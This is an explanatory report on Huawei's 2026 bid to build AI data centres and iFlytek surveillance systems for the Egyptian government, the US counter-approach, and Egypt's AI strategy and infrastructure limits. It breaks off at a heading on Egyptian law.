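# Huawei's bid to build Egypt's government AI data centres and the US response (2026)

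## What happened in Cairo in August 2026?

The Egyptian government formally invited bids to build artificial-intelligence data centres for state use. Huawei, the Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, proposed building them within 12 months using 2,008 of its own Ascend chips. Bloomberg News reported the proposal on 26 August 2026. It also reported that the US State Department had contacted Microsoft and the two leading American designers of AI chips, Nvidia and AMD, about a rival offer. China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo six days after the report.

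The order would be tiny by AI industry standards. It drew attention because Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips outside China without completing a deal, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*, and because American infrastructure companies had not historically treated Egypt as a market.

### The machines

An ordinary data centre houses computers that store information and run routine software. Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, gave databases, accounting programs and online services as examples in an interview for Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. He said an AI data centre depends on specialised processors that can quickly process large amounts of video, images and text, and that its operators can also use it to train AI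 models.

Engineers call those processors accelerators; journalists mostly call them AI chips. The central processor in a laptop can do almost anything, but only a few things at a time. An accelerator is built mainly to multiply and add very large grids of numbers, running thousands of these operations at once, which is nearly all the work an AI model involves. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because the company first sold such chips for drawing video-game images. Huawei's accelerators are the Ascend family. The models relevant to the Egyptian case are the older 910B, the 910C and the newer 950 series, which includes the 950DT.

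A single accelerator can't train a large model in any reasonable time, so engineers connect many of them over a very fast network and divide the calculation among them. The accelerators exchange partial results continually. The linked group is called a cluster, and it works like one machine for the person submitting a job. The number of chips is only a rough guide to what a cluster can do, because chips sit idle while waiting for results from other chips.

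To train a model, a computer runs through many examples, compares the model's output with the correct output, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (often billions of them) to reduce the error. It repeats this for days or months. Inference is the use of the finished model: someone types a question, or a camera sends in a picture, and the model returns an answer. A ministry that wanted its own Arabic-language assistant would need training once for each version, but inference every time a civil servant asked the assistant something. Training ties up many chips on one job, while inference is a steady stream of small jobs, so older chips may be good enough for it.

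Huawei offered 1,408 chips of the 950 series for a training cloud and 600 chips for two inference clusters, but did not specify whether the 600 would be 950s or 910Bs. Some coverage confused training with inference. Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) describes the 600 chips as controlling AI models during their development, whereas inference means running trained models.

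Egypt does not make such chips, and The Next Web concludes that this "leaves the US or China". That is about right if it refers to the chips' designers. Nvidia's accelerators are made in Taiwan, but Nvidia designs them, and the US government claims control over where they may go.

The field is small partly because a competitive accelerator takes years of design work, a great deal of money, and access to one of the very few factories able to make it. Software narrows the field further, because most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei has had to build an alternative, CANN. *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, an essay by the consultancy theCUBE Research, notes that CANN has a smaller community of users and tools. Firms in other countries design accelerators too, but a government that wants a couple of thousand of them, along with the building, software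 and technical support, has few suppliers to choose from outside the United States and China.

One legal term comes up in nearly every account. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. So has iFlytek, the Chinese speech and surveillance company that is Huawei's partner in the Egyptian offer, although Alhurra notes that the department gave different reasons for the two. News stories often shorten this to "blacklisted", which can leave the impression that nobody may buy from Huawei. The list works in the other direction: it restricts what others may ship to the company. (Commerce Department guidance from 2025 on the use of some Ascend chips is a separate matter, and that guidance does bear on buyers.)

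### From the tender to the Bloomberg report

Huawei submitted its proposal after the tender was issued, and Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026) dates the submission to August. The Next Web and Alhurra give the fullest accounts, but neither dates the tender, names the ministry or agency behind it, or mentions any bidder besides Huawei.

After the Trump administration learned of the proposal, the State Department contacted the three American companies. How the administration found out, and how long it took to act, is not public. The department must have begun contacting the companies before 26 August, because Bloomberg reported it that day. theCUBE Research's essay is mistaken in saying that American engagement picked up only after the bid became public.

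The Chinese government announced Xi's trip on the day of the Bloomberg report, according to theCUBE Research. Xi arrived on 1 September for his first visit to Egypt since 2016. The close timing has encouraged writers to treat the bid and the visit as one Chinese campaign. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, describes Xi as "giving presidential weight" to the deal. That may be so, but a company answering a tender works to the buyer's timetable, and nobody has produced evidence that Huawei or the Chinese government timed the offer to the trip.

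### What the account rests on

Almost everything publicly known about the bid comes from one Bloomberg report by Mackenzie Hawkins, with contributions from Gao Yuan and Matt Day. Hawkins drew on unnamed people familiar with the matter and on documents she had reviewed, including a 102-page Huawei presentation.

The documents are strong evidence of what Huawei proposed, including the chip counts, the schedule and the choice of iFlytek as a partner, but weaker evidence of what the Egyptian government wants. Neither The Next Web nor Alhurra quotes the tender, so outsiders can't tell which features the government asked for and which Huawei's sales staff added to please it. That uncertainty matters most for the surveillance tools in the offer.

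The account of the American side relies more heavily on unnamed people. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* cites people familiar with those discussions for its report of the approach to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A State Department spokesperson spoke on the record but only in general terms, calling Egypt "one of dozens of countries with whom we are speaking" about American AI. This is consistent with the reported approach but does not confirm it.

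Huawei and Microsoft declined to comment. Nvidia, AMD and iFlytek did not respond, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Such silence is normal during a procurement and is poor evidence for or against Bloomberg's account. Still, no party to the tender has publicly confirmed that account, and Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026), published a day after Bloomberg's report, named no American company that had agreed to take part.

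The number of articles on the bid shouldn't add much to anyone's confidence, because they repeat a single Bloomberg report. Business Today Egypt, which might have had its own contacts in the government, relied wholly on Bloomberg, and the trade press did the same for the facts of the bid. Alhurra added interviews with Azzam and a cybersecurity consultant, Mohamed Magdy, but they were commenting on the reported proposal and did not claim to have seen it. None of this makes the Bloomberg report doubtful. Its reporter had the bidder's own documents, which are about as good a source as a story like this gets.

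According to Alhurra, the value of Huawei's offer, the date of the government's decision, and whether any American counterproposal had reached Cairo were still undisclosed when Xi's visit began. The missing price is probably the most serious gap, because without it nobody outside the negotiation can judge whether the offer was cheap, or whether Huawei or a Chinese state bank was subsidising it. It was also unclear what an American proposal would contain, and whether the US government would limit what Egypt could do with the technology.

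According to the August reports, US officials asked three companies about making a rival offer. Some later accounts claim more. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, states that Washington "responded with a rival offer", but gives no terms, bidder or date. The phrase therefore looks like a loose summary of the same Bloomberg story rather than new reporting.

### Was Egypt "testing" Ascend chips?

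The Next Web, Alhurra, Channel Insider and MEA Tech Watch describe a tender and a written proposal. Some retellings say Egypt was testing Huawei's chips, but none of these outlets reports that Egyptian engineers ran models on Ascend hardware to measure its speed and reliability before the government committed any money.

A trial in Egypt would also fit poorly with Bloomberg's statement that a completed sale could be the first known export of Ascend chips, because the trial hardware would already have had to leave China. Huawei could have run the trial remotely or quietly sent a few samples, but no reporting supports either explanation.

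The closest thing to a preview of the bid was Huawei's AI Data Center Innovation Summit, a sales event held in Egypt in April 2026. Huawei presented its plans for North Africa there and released a reference design for AI data centres in the region. Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026) reported the event from a company press release, which mentions officials and executives in the audience. This promotional material shows at most that Huawei was courting Egyptian buyers some months before the bid came to light.

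The word "testing" most likely came from headlines. Bloomberg's headline, "Huawei AI Data Center Bid in Egypt Spurs US to Mull Counter", doesn't mention a test, but the article's web address, visible in the link that Adeli gives, contains the words "ascend chips test us tech diplomacy". That phrase means that the chips are a test of American diplomacy. A hurried reader or a program that summarises news could easily conclude that Ascend chips were being tested in Egypt.

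Other outlets also described the case as a test. AInauten's news summary *Huawei AI Data Center Bid in Egypt Spurs US to Mull Counter* called it "a test run for American tech diplomacy". MEA Tech Watch used the phrase "major overseas test for Ascend AI" in a heading, above paragraphs about how winning the contract would affect Huawei's sales abroad. Channel Insider wrote that Egypt's decision "will test more than Huawei's chips". Each meant a test of whether foreign governments will buy from Huawei, or of whether American officials can stop them.

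Judging by the public evidence, the Egyptian government has only a sales presentation from Huawei. If Egyptian engineers had tried the chips, the government would also have its own measurements to compare with Huawei's figures.

### The two "firsts"

Bloomberg attached two claims of novelty to the case, and both carry conditions that tend to fall away in retelling.

The project, if Huawei completes it, could be the first known export of Ascend chips. Huawei has only bid for the work, however, and it could have shipped chips abroad before without disclosing it. Sources also differ on the scope of the claim. Channel Insider describes the project as the first publicly confirmed export of Ascend accelerators, Business Today Egypt as the first major export deal for Huawei's advanced AI chips, and Adeli as the first known export of the most advanced Ascend models. A small earlier sale of 910B chips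 would disprove the first of these claims but not the other two.

Earlier episodes give a reason for caution. Huawei had already approached possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand without finalising a deal, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*. In May 2025 the Malaysian government presented itself as the first country to adopt Ascend hardware on a national scale, according to Malay Mail (2025), and then backed away. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that Bloomberg described that project as the first known case of a foreign government "opting for Chinese accelerators over American technology", but also that the government was still evaluating the chips. A government's decision to use the chips, or its announcement of one, would not count as an export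 until the chips were delivered.

The other claim is that the Egyptian tender may be the first time the United States and China have competed directly for a single government AI project. The claim has to specify a single project because Brazil, as The Next Web points out, is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American. It also requires two competitors, and as of 26 August the public record held only one bid, from Huawei. theCUBE Research describes Egypt without qualification as the first country "to receive bids from both superpowers", but says a few lines later that the American counter-offer consisted of outreach to three companies.

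## Why does Egypt want AI data centres, and what limits it?

The Egyptian government was planning to buy AI computing on a large scale well before Huawei's proposal became public. The plan is in the second edition of its *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which covers 2025 to 2030. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the cabinet created in 2019, built the strategy around 21 initiatives. Two of them closely match the tender: a national Arabic-language model and a domestic data centre with enough GPUs to train and run such models.

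The council wants public bodies to use AI for tasks such as transcribing court proceedings, screening patients for eye disease, predicting crop pests and gauging public opinion. Courts have already used a speech recogniser for Egyptian-accented Arabic to produce their minutes, and the government reports that it is 94.1% accurate.

Egypt starts from a low base. The strategy's list of past achievements includes one high-performance computer with 68 GPUs, and Huawei has offered about thirty times as many chips. The council also scored Egypt's overall AI capacity at 43.6 out of 100, below all six countries it chose for comparison. Turkey, the next lowest, scored 45.2, Saudi Arabia 63.6 and China 89.1.

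The Egyptian government wants to avoid using accelerators rented abroad for its own data, although renting is often the cheaper way to begin. Its strategy gives high priority to keeping data inside the country, and one stated purpose of the domestic data centre is to reduce the amount that crosses the border. To buy the hardware, the government plans to assess its needs each year, negotiate with two or more manufacturers, and sign long-term contracts. It would therefore see an American counter-offer as an ordinary part of the purchase.

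The language model is further along than the data centre. The government launched it in February 2026 under the name Karnak, according to theCUBE Research. A large language model is a program trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, which lets it translate, summarise or answer questions. The strategy called for a general Arabic model, with versions for particular industries built on top of it. Karnak came out before anyone had won the tender, so Egypt evidently didn't need Huawei's 2,008 chips to have a national model. Egypt would need more computing power to train larger successors and to run any version for millions of people.

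theCUBE Research argues that Karnak is the more valuable asset, because a country that owns its model and rents its computing has more control than one that owns the building and depends on foreign models. There is something to this. A model's trained numbers are a file, and engineers can copy the file to another supplier's machines. But they would still have to adapt and test the software around it, especially if they were moving between Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN.

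### What the 7.7% target measures

Accounts of Egypt's AI plans usually cite a target of 7.7% of GDP by 2030, but they differ on what it covers. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* reports that Amr Talaat, then the communications minister, planned to raise AI's share of GDP to that level. The OECD's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of national AI policies, gives the same percentage for the whole information and communications technology (ICT) sector. The ICT target would be far easier to reach, because phone companies, software firms and call centres already count towards it.

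The confusion comes from the Egyptian government's own document, which lists a 7.7% contribution from the ICT sector as a goal but attributes 7.7% to AI in a chart near the end. The goal's footnote leads to a 2018 press release in which the consulting firm PwC Middle East forecast what AI would add to the region's economies. Gulf News' *AI to contribute $320b to Middle East GDP by 2030* gives PwC's figure for Egypt as 7.7%.

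The 7.7% figure began as a consultancy's forecast about AI, but the strategy applied it to the larger ICT sector. The official target is best read as one for ICT, since both versions of the goals list present it that way. Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* gives a target of more than $42.7 billion for AI. That would be 7.7% of an economy of about $555 billion, so it is probably the original forecast converted to dollars.

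Other figures in the strategy also need care. One passage has the number of AI specialists doubling to 30,000 by 2030, which implies about 15,000 today, but a note elsewhere gives the current number as 1,401. The strategy also proposes a national AI fund of $430 million to $860 million. That range is derived from what other countries spend relative to GDP and isn't a budget. theCUBE Research describes planned investment of $500 million to $860 million *a year* from the 2026/27 financial year, a much bigger commitment than the strategy contains.

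### Computing for the state, and computing for export

Huawei responded to a tender for computing that the Egyptian state would use itself. The government had already announced three fully state-owned data centres in October 2025 (A.Moneim, 2025, *Egypt to establish three state-owned data centres to advance digital transformation*). The centres are meant to host government applications and manage data for ministries and agencies. Alhurra and theCUBE Research do not link them to the tender, and a centre that stores ministry records does not necessarily contain AI accelerators.

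Ministers also want foreign companies to build data centres in Egypt and sell computing to customers abroad. This ambition is newer and much larger. On 24 May 2026 the cabinet announced that it was preparing a national strategy to make Egypt a hub for data traffic and digital services, according to Arab Finance's *Egypt drafts national strategy to regulate data centers, boost digital services* (2026). The electricity, communications and investment ministers met on 18 June to work on it. Middle East AI News' *Egypt to draft national data centre strategy* reports that they agreed to map possible sites and form a joint working group. Digital Policy Alert's *Egyptian Government announced National Strategy for Data Centres and Cloud Computing* (2026) lists the strategy as "under deliberation" from that date.

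By October, Raafat Hendy, Talaat's successor as minister, had told a forum that Egypt would build five to seven "mega data centres" over four to five years, with several serving international markets by 2030. Telecompaper's *Egypt targets up to 7 mega data centres in 5-year technology push* gives no cost, list of sites or definition of "mega", and the plan is for now a minister's aspiration.

Egypt's government might well want to sell computing abroad because the country's digital exports already bring in more than the Suez Canal, for decades one of its main earners of foreign currency. Digital exports, which are mostly services that Egyptians perform for clients abroad, reached $7.4 billion, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt’s digital exports leap by 124% to $7.4 bln in 7 years*. The canal now brings in about $4.67 billion, according to theCUBE Research.

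### What an operator would find in Egypt

Egypt's main selling point is its location. Submarine cables between Europe, Asia and Africa cross Egyptian land and waters, as Alhurra notes, so a data centre near them can reach users on three continents with little delay. The short delay matters more for inference, where a person is waiting for a reply, than for training, which a company can do almost anywhere with cheap power.

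An operator would also find customers and staff in Egypt, which has well over 100 million people. More than 270 centres there already provide services to clients abroad and employ over 160,000 people, according to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt's ICT sector grows 20.3% as government eyes AI hub status*. Ahram Online reports that 500,000 people received ICT training in the 2024/25 financial year, up from about 4,000 six years earlier. But that total covers all kinds of courses, and the strategy lists a shortage of highly qualified senior professionals as one of Egypt's weaknesses.

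Egypt's data centre rules are fairly welcoming. Under 2023 regulations, foreign investors don't have to register with the telecoms regulator, according to Business Monthly's *Egypt Eyes Data Center Growth Amid Concerns Over Economic Impact* (2026). Egyptian companies need a licence to host other firms' services. Licences last 15 years and let the holder arrange its own connection to the submarine cables.

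Despite these advantages, Egypt has relatively few data centres. In early 2025 it had 14, or 5.5% of the region's total, according to a count that EnterpriseAM, an Egyptian business newsletter, took from an online directory. Saudi Arabia had 36, the United Arab Emirates 32, and Oman, with a small fraction of Egypt's population, 15. Business Monthly cites a different database that listed 13 centres in Egypt in April 2026, belonging to seven providers, and a research firm's estimate that nine more were under development. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, and the number of buildings is a poor measure of computing power, but the counts show no sign of rapid growth.

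The largest recent step is a licence that Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure signed with the telecoms regulator in June 2026. The company is to spend about $400 million on the first phase of a data centre for hosting and cloud services, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt signs USD 400 mln data centre deal with Hassan Allam*. Other projects are at an earlier stage. In March the government was in talks with Renergy Group about a $1 billion centre in Sinai. The state electricity transmission company has agreed with a firm called Heca Data to study how much power a proposed centre would need, according to Business Today Egypt's *EETC & Heca Data study electricity needs for planned data center*. Such talks and studies often don't lead to a data centre. EnterpriseAM's list from early 2025 included a $1.8 billion healthcare data centre that a Spanish medical consultancy was only looking into.

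### Electricity and water

Investors' first worry is the power supply. During electricity shortages in 2023 and 2024, Egypt's grid operator cut off one district after another in rolling blackouts, which theCUBE Research attributes to falling supplies of natural gas. A data centre runs day and night. Batteries and diesel generators can keep it running through a short outage, but the equipment and fuel add to its costs. EnterpriseAM thought some investors would remain unconvinced however often officials promised reliable power.

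Arab Finance reports that Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly tied new data centres to the availability of electricity when the cabinet discussed the data-centre strategy in May, and that the electricity ministry had by then identified possible sites with access to renewable power. Egypt has plenty of sun and, in places, strong wind, but neither is available around the clock, so a centre that relied on them would still need storage or a dependable grid connection.

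How much this matters depends on which of the two ambitions is in question. If each of Huawei's 2,008 accelerators needed 2 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and cooling (a rough assumption), the whole installation would draw about 4 megawatts. *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics* (Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues, 2025) puts Africa's total demand for data-centre capacity at about 400 megawatts, rising to between 1,500 and 2,200 by 2030. Egypt's grid can surely supply 4 megawatts, even with blackouts elsewhere, if the government gives the site priority. Five to seven centres large enough to be called "mega" would be harder to supply, and they would compete with households and factories for the same gas.

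Water is a smaller but similar problem. Many data centres evaporate water for cooling, and they need more of it in a hot climate. Egypt is already short of about 7 billion cubic metres of water a year, according to EnterpriseAM. The newsletter also found gaps in the domestic fibre network, so Egypt may lack the capacity to carry data from the shore to an industrial park despite its excellent position on the world's submarine cables.

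### Dollars, debt and imported chips

Egypt has to import its accelerators, whoever designs them, and pay in a currency the seller will accept. The government collects taxes in Egyptian pounds. It gets dollars from exports, tourism, Suez Canal fees, remittances and borrowing. It also needs those dollars for fuel, wheat and debt payments.

An analyst's essay from theCUBE Research gives the most pointed account of this squeeze, though its figures are best treated as approximate. It puts Egypt's debt to foreign creditors at over $165 billion and its Suez Canal revenue at $4.67 billion. The canal earned about $10 billion in 2023, before attacks on ships in the Red Sea drove much of the traffic around southern Africa. Egypt's loan programme with the International Monetary Fund ends in December 2026. Egypt has also doubled its currency swap with China, under which the two central banks lend each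 other their own currencies. The swap gives Egypt yuan to pay Chinese suppliers without spending dollars, though it must eventually repay the yuan.

theCUBE Research concludes that the choice of supplier is mainly financial, and that an American bid in dollars without cheap credit could not compete. That goes further than the evidence allows. Its essay describes Huawei's offer as being in a currency Egypt can get hold of, but neither the price nor the payment terms of the offer are public. The sums may also be smaller than the talk of national debt suggests. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,008 accelerators would cost about $60 million, and even a final bill several times that, once the buildings, software and surveillance systems were included, would be within reach of a government that can raise $165 billion abroad.

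The shortage of hard currency limits the export plan more. A single $1 billion centre would cost more than the maximum proposed size of the AI fund, and much of the money would go abroad for chips and electrical equipment before the centre earned anything. Presumably this is why the ministers are designing incentives for global cloud companies, which would bring their own dollars.

Money also can't remove Egypt's dependence on a foreign supplier. Mohamed Azzam, the technology-management specialist whom Alhurra interviewed, warned that relying on one company for processors, software and cloud services would make it expensive to leave. He said an American or European supplier would pose the same risk. He recommended training Egyptian engineers and having Egyptian firms help run the system. Egypt has been asking Huawei for something similar for years.

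### Huawei's long start

Huawei chose Cairo for its North African headquarters in 1999. El Kadi (2025), in *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South*, estimates that the company employs about 1,000 people in Egypt, roughly 70% of them local. It grew by supplying telecoms networks at low prices and sometimes helping to arrange the financing. In 2018 it helped Telecom Egypt, the national phone company, obtain a $200 million loan for a 4G mobile network, with the Bank of China and a Chinese state export insurer taking part.

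Huawei moved from networks into computing in May 2024, when it announced a cloud region in Cairo, a group of data centres from which it would rent out computing and storage to customers nearby. The region was the first in North Africa by any cloud provider, according to TechChannel News' *Middle East and Africa becomes key battleground for US-China trade war*, and was to serve 28 African countries. Huawei launched its own Arabic language model at about the same time. It also pledged to invest $300 million in Egypt over five years in cloud services, training and a network of local partners.

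Egypt and China announced five technology agreements that September. According to Alhurra, the plans included a fund of up to $300 million for technology investments, an open-source Arabic language model, chip-design research, courses for workers and a larger Huawei presence in Egypt. The fund is separate from Huawei's own pledge, which is the same size. Two years before the bid, Egypt was already discussing with Chinese partners much of what a ministry would want from an AI supplier. It is harder to establish how much of this the partners have carried out.

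### What Egypt asked for and what it got

El Kadi, an Oxford researcher who once worked in Huawei's Algiers office, has made the closest study of this relationship, based on 107 interviews in Egypt and Algeria between October 2021 and July 2024. The interviewees included 25 current or former staff of Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE, 14 from their competitors Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco, and 13 policymakers. The study predates the AI bid. It is stronger on training and local operations than on prices because El Kadi found the two governments' contracts with Huawei hard to obtain.

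El Kadi's main finding is that Huawei adapted to what each government wanted rather than imposing a Chinese blueprint. Egypt asked for infrastructure, skills and research. It got the infrastructure, which was a real gain for a country short of cash because the networks were competitively priced and came with a loan.

Huawei's training courses in Egypt mainly taught students to install and maintain the company's own equipment. Huawei began opening academies at Egyptian universities in 2013, and in 2019 it agreed with three ministries on a programme that aimed to set up 100 academies and certify 4,000 people. Its certificates cost $100 to $500, compared with $200 to $600 for certificates from Cisco, the American network company that had long dominated the field, and Huawei waived its fees during the pandemic. Graduates with these certificates can find work, often with companies that use Huawei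 equipment. But El Kadi concludes that the programmes did little to help Egyptian firms develop their own technology.

Egypt got least in research. In 2017, shortly after the government adopted a plan to make the country a centre of innovation, Huawei opened an "OpenLab" in Cairo, one of eight in the world at the time. The lab occupies 400 square metres and adapts existing products for areas such as public safety, city management and education. When El Kadi interviewed an engineer there in 2022, the lab had no plans to work on AI or other advanced technology. Huawei keeps that research in China and in richer countries with stronger protection for intellectual property.

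Algeria bargained harder but ended up no better off. Its government banned imports of 900 products in 2018, including mobile phones, and Huawei responded by opening a smartphone factory near Algiers the next year. The factory employed about 140 Algerians, but they assembled ready-made kits from China, which officials came to call "disguised import". Production stopped in January 2021 after the government banned the kits too. In 2024, Algeria's president gave Huawei the contract for a large government data centre without an open tender, whereas Egypt has called for bids.

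El Kadi cites research in Kenya and Nigeria which found that Huawei, much like its Western competitors, limits what it teaches because no firm wants to train its future rivals. Egypt can expect whichever company wins the AI tender to teach its engineers how to operate the machines. If Egypt wants more, such as the ability to modify the software or run the system without the supplier, it should write that into the contract.

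### American companies in Egypt

American technology companies are in Egypt mostly as employers. Fifty-nine of them run service centres there, according to Business Today Egypt, so they know the quality of Egyptian engineers. They have put far less into selling computing to the Egyptian state. American AI companies and technology diplomats concentrated on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Alhurra, citing Bloomberg. Microsoft and Amazon were investing in data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia, while EnterpriseAM judged that Egypt had yet to see a real rise in interest.

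The companies had commercial reasons for this. The Gulf states have more money and more reliable power than Egypt, and their governments were ready to buy far more chips. As a result, Huawei could bid in the tender with a local cloud business, about 1,000 staff and many contacts in the ministries, while an American group would have to build most of this from scratch.

Egyptian officials have been trying to change the balance. The strategy includes a programme for partnerships with the largest cloud companies. In April 2026, four months before Huawei's bid became public, Industry Minister Khaled Hashem told local media that American firms had an opportunity to build AI data centres for industry in Egypt and neighbouring markets, Business Monthly reports. By November, the US technology company Aedan Looking Glass had joined a Saudi-backed developer in a plan for a $750 million centre in the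 New Administrative Capital outside Cairo, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026).

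## What did Huawei offer to build, and for what uses?

Huawei offered Egypt chips, data centres to house them, and surveillance software from its partner iFlytek. The fullest account of the proposal is *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), an Arabic version of the Bloomberg report published by the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. It lists the intended uses as military work, surveillance and other government business.

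Almost nothing is known about the military use. Neither Al-Eqtisadiah nor Alhurra names a branch of the armed forces or a task. An army could use AI computing to pick out targets in drone footage or to translate manuals, two tasks that raise very different concerns. More is known about the surveillance use because Huawei's 102-page presentation described products for it.

### The training cloud and the inference clusters

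About 70% of the chips (1,408 of 2,008) would form a training cloud. "Cloud" here most likely means that engineers in different ministries could reserve a share of the chips remotely, so each ministry wouldn't have to buy its own. They could train a model from scratch, but more often they would probably train an existing model a little further on Egyptian examples, which needs far less computing. An obvious use would be training a larger version of Karnak, the national Arabic model.

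The other 600 chips would make up two inference clusters. The published accounts don't explain why there would be two. The second might be a backup in case the first lost power, or Huawei might have wanted to keep police and military work on separate machines from civilian work. That would be valuable because when two agencies share a cluster, only software settings keep one from reading the other's data.

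Huawei's 12-month schedule covers the project's infrastructure, but it is unclear whether it also covers connecting the surveillance software to cameras and government records. That work can easily take longer than installing computers, because agencies keep their records in different formats and may be reluctant to share them.

### What iFlytek would add

iFlytek built its business on speech recognition, but the products reported in the Egyptian offer mostly concern video. One set would recognise vehicles and individual people and check them against a national population database. Another would provide what the presentation calls "situation awareness", a term that armed forces and emergency services use for knowing what is happening across an area at a given moment. A single platform would combine them into a "one screen panoramic view of the city", in the presentation's words as The Next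 Web quotes them.

iFlytek also suits Huawei for a technical reason. Its AI model already runs on Ascend chips, according to theCUBE Research, so Huawei could offer working applications without first having to convert them from Nvidia's software.

One slide showed examples of "basic video applications" with the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police. The two companies most likely reused material from systems they had built for Chinese police forces. If so, they were offering Egypt something close to a Chinese police product and saw no reason to hide it. The slide is not evidence that the ministry took part in the bid or would see Egyptian footage. theCUBE Research claims that Egypt was in effect receiving a "deployment guide", but one slide out of 102 is weak evidence for that.

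### From a camera to a name

The design offered to Egypt isn't public, but in systems of this type, a camera generally sends video to a computer, where a detection model searches the frames for faces and number plates and marks where each one is.

Number plates are the easier case. A second model reads the characters, which on Egyptian plates are Arabic letters and numerals, and the computer looks them up in the vehicle register to find the owner.

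A face recognition model converts the image of a face into a list of a few hundred numbers, called a template. Developers train the model to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The operator has already used the same model to create and store a template of every cardholder from their national identity card photograph. The computer compares the new template with the stored ones and reports a match if the closest is similar enough.

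The system uses the matched template to find the person's identity number, then uses that number to find their civil registry entry, which gives a name, an address and perhaps relatives. It then saves the time and the camera's location. After some weeks, these sightings form a record of where the person goes and whom they meet. The operator sees the results on a map alongside live video, all on a single screen.

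Accelerators are used mostly for inference in the detection and recognition steps, because the models have to process video from every camera many times a second. Comparing a face with the stored templates takes much less computation. If each template holds 512 two-byte numbers, it takes up about one kilobyte, so templates for 100 million people would need about 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. Comparing one face with all of them takes about 51 billion multiplications, which a single modern accelerator can do in well under a second. Looking up the registry entry doesn't need an AI chip.

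Attaching a name and address to a face in the street, the step that exposes a person most, is an ordinary database query, so a government can do it without advanced chips. Better chips let it watch more cameras at once, although some cameras now have small processors that do the detection themselves. The surveillance products would also hardly need the training cloud, because iFlytek would presumably bring models it had already trained. Engineers might use the cloud to adjust those models to Egyptian faces and number plates.

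Searching a whole population also produces more false matches. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. If police compare a passer-by with a list of 1,000 suspects, the chance of a false match is about one in a thousand. If they compare the same passer-by with 100 million registry photographs, they should expect about 100 false matches. Even with one error per billion comparisons, roughly one search in ten would produce a false match. The operator can reduce these errors by requiring a closer resemblance, but the system will then miss more of the people police are looking for. No accuracy figures for iFlytek's products have emerged from the Egyptian tender.

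### iFlytek's record in China

The US Commerce Department put iFlytek on the Entity List in October 2019, saying that it and 27 other Chinese organisations were implicated in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. The authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in that region of western China. The department had listed Huawei five months earlier over a different accusation, that it had breached US sanctions on Iran.

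US officials can add a company to the Entity List without first proving their case in court, and those who listed iFlytek worked for a government in open rivalry with China. The listing is a reason to look closely at iFlytek, but it doesn't establish what any particular product did.

According to theCUBE Research, Human Rights Watch has documented that iFlytek supplied voiceprint technology to China's Ministry of Public Security. Voiceprint technology identifies speakers by comparing features of their voices with stored recordings. Police with a large enough collection of recordings can use it to identify an unknown speaker on a telephone call.

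This is evidence about iFlytek's customers and abilities. The reported offer to Egypt doesn't mention voiceprints, though a buyer could probably add them later because iFlytek already has the technology.

### Huawei's work for other African governments

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept encrypted communications and track political opponents. Huawei rejected the allegations. The newspaper found no evidence that the Chinese government or Huawei's leadership was directly involved, as theCUBE Research acknowledges.

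Those cases show how a supplier's engineers could become involved in political policing without instruction from headquarters, because a security agency that has trouble with a difficult system will naturally turn to the people who maintain it. The cases involved telephones and messages, so they can't show how a government would use a camera network. The precedent is relevant in Egypt because rights groups have for years accused the authorities there of jailing peaceful critics.

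theCUBE Research describes Huawei's offer as "vendor-operated", meaning that Huawei's own staff would run the Egyptian system from day to day. Neither Al-Eqtisadiah nor The Next Web reports this. The theCUBE Research essay also advertises its author's paid assessments of the kind of risk it discusses, so its more alarming descriptions need support from other sources.

Another danger is that the supplier's home country might spy on the buyer. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which had Huawei equipment, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. Everyone involved denied it, and nobody has publicly confirmed how the data left the building.

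Putting the servers in Egypt would not rule this out. Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that local servers don't guarantee local control of the software, the encryption keys or the system updates. A company that holds the keys can read the stored data, and it can change what the software does if it writes the updates. Mohamed Azzam, the technology-management specialist, told Alhurra that Egypt would need access to all three to have real national control, especially if the system held population records or served the military.

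### What Egyptian law would restrain

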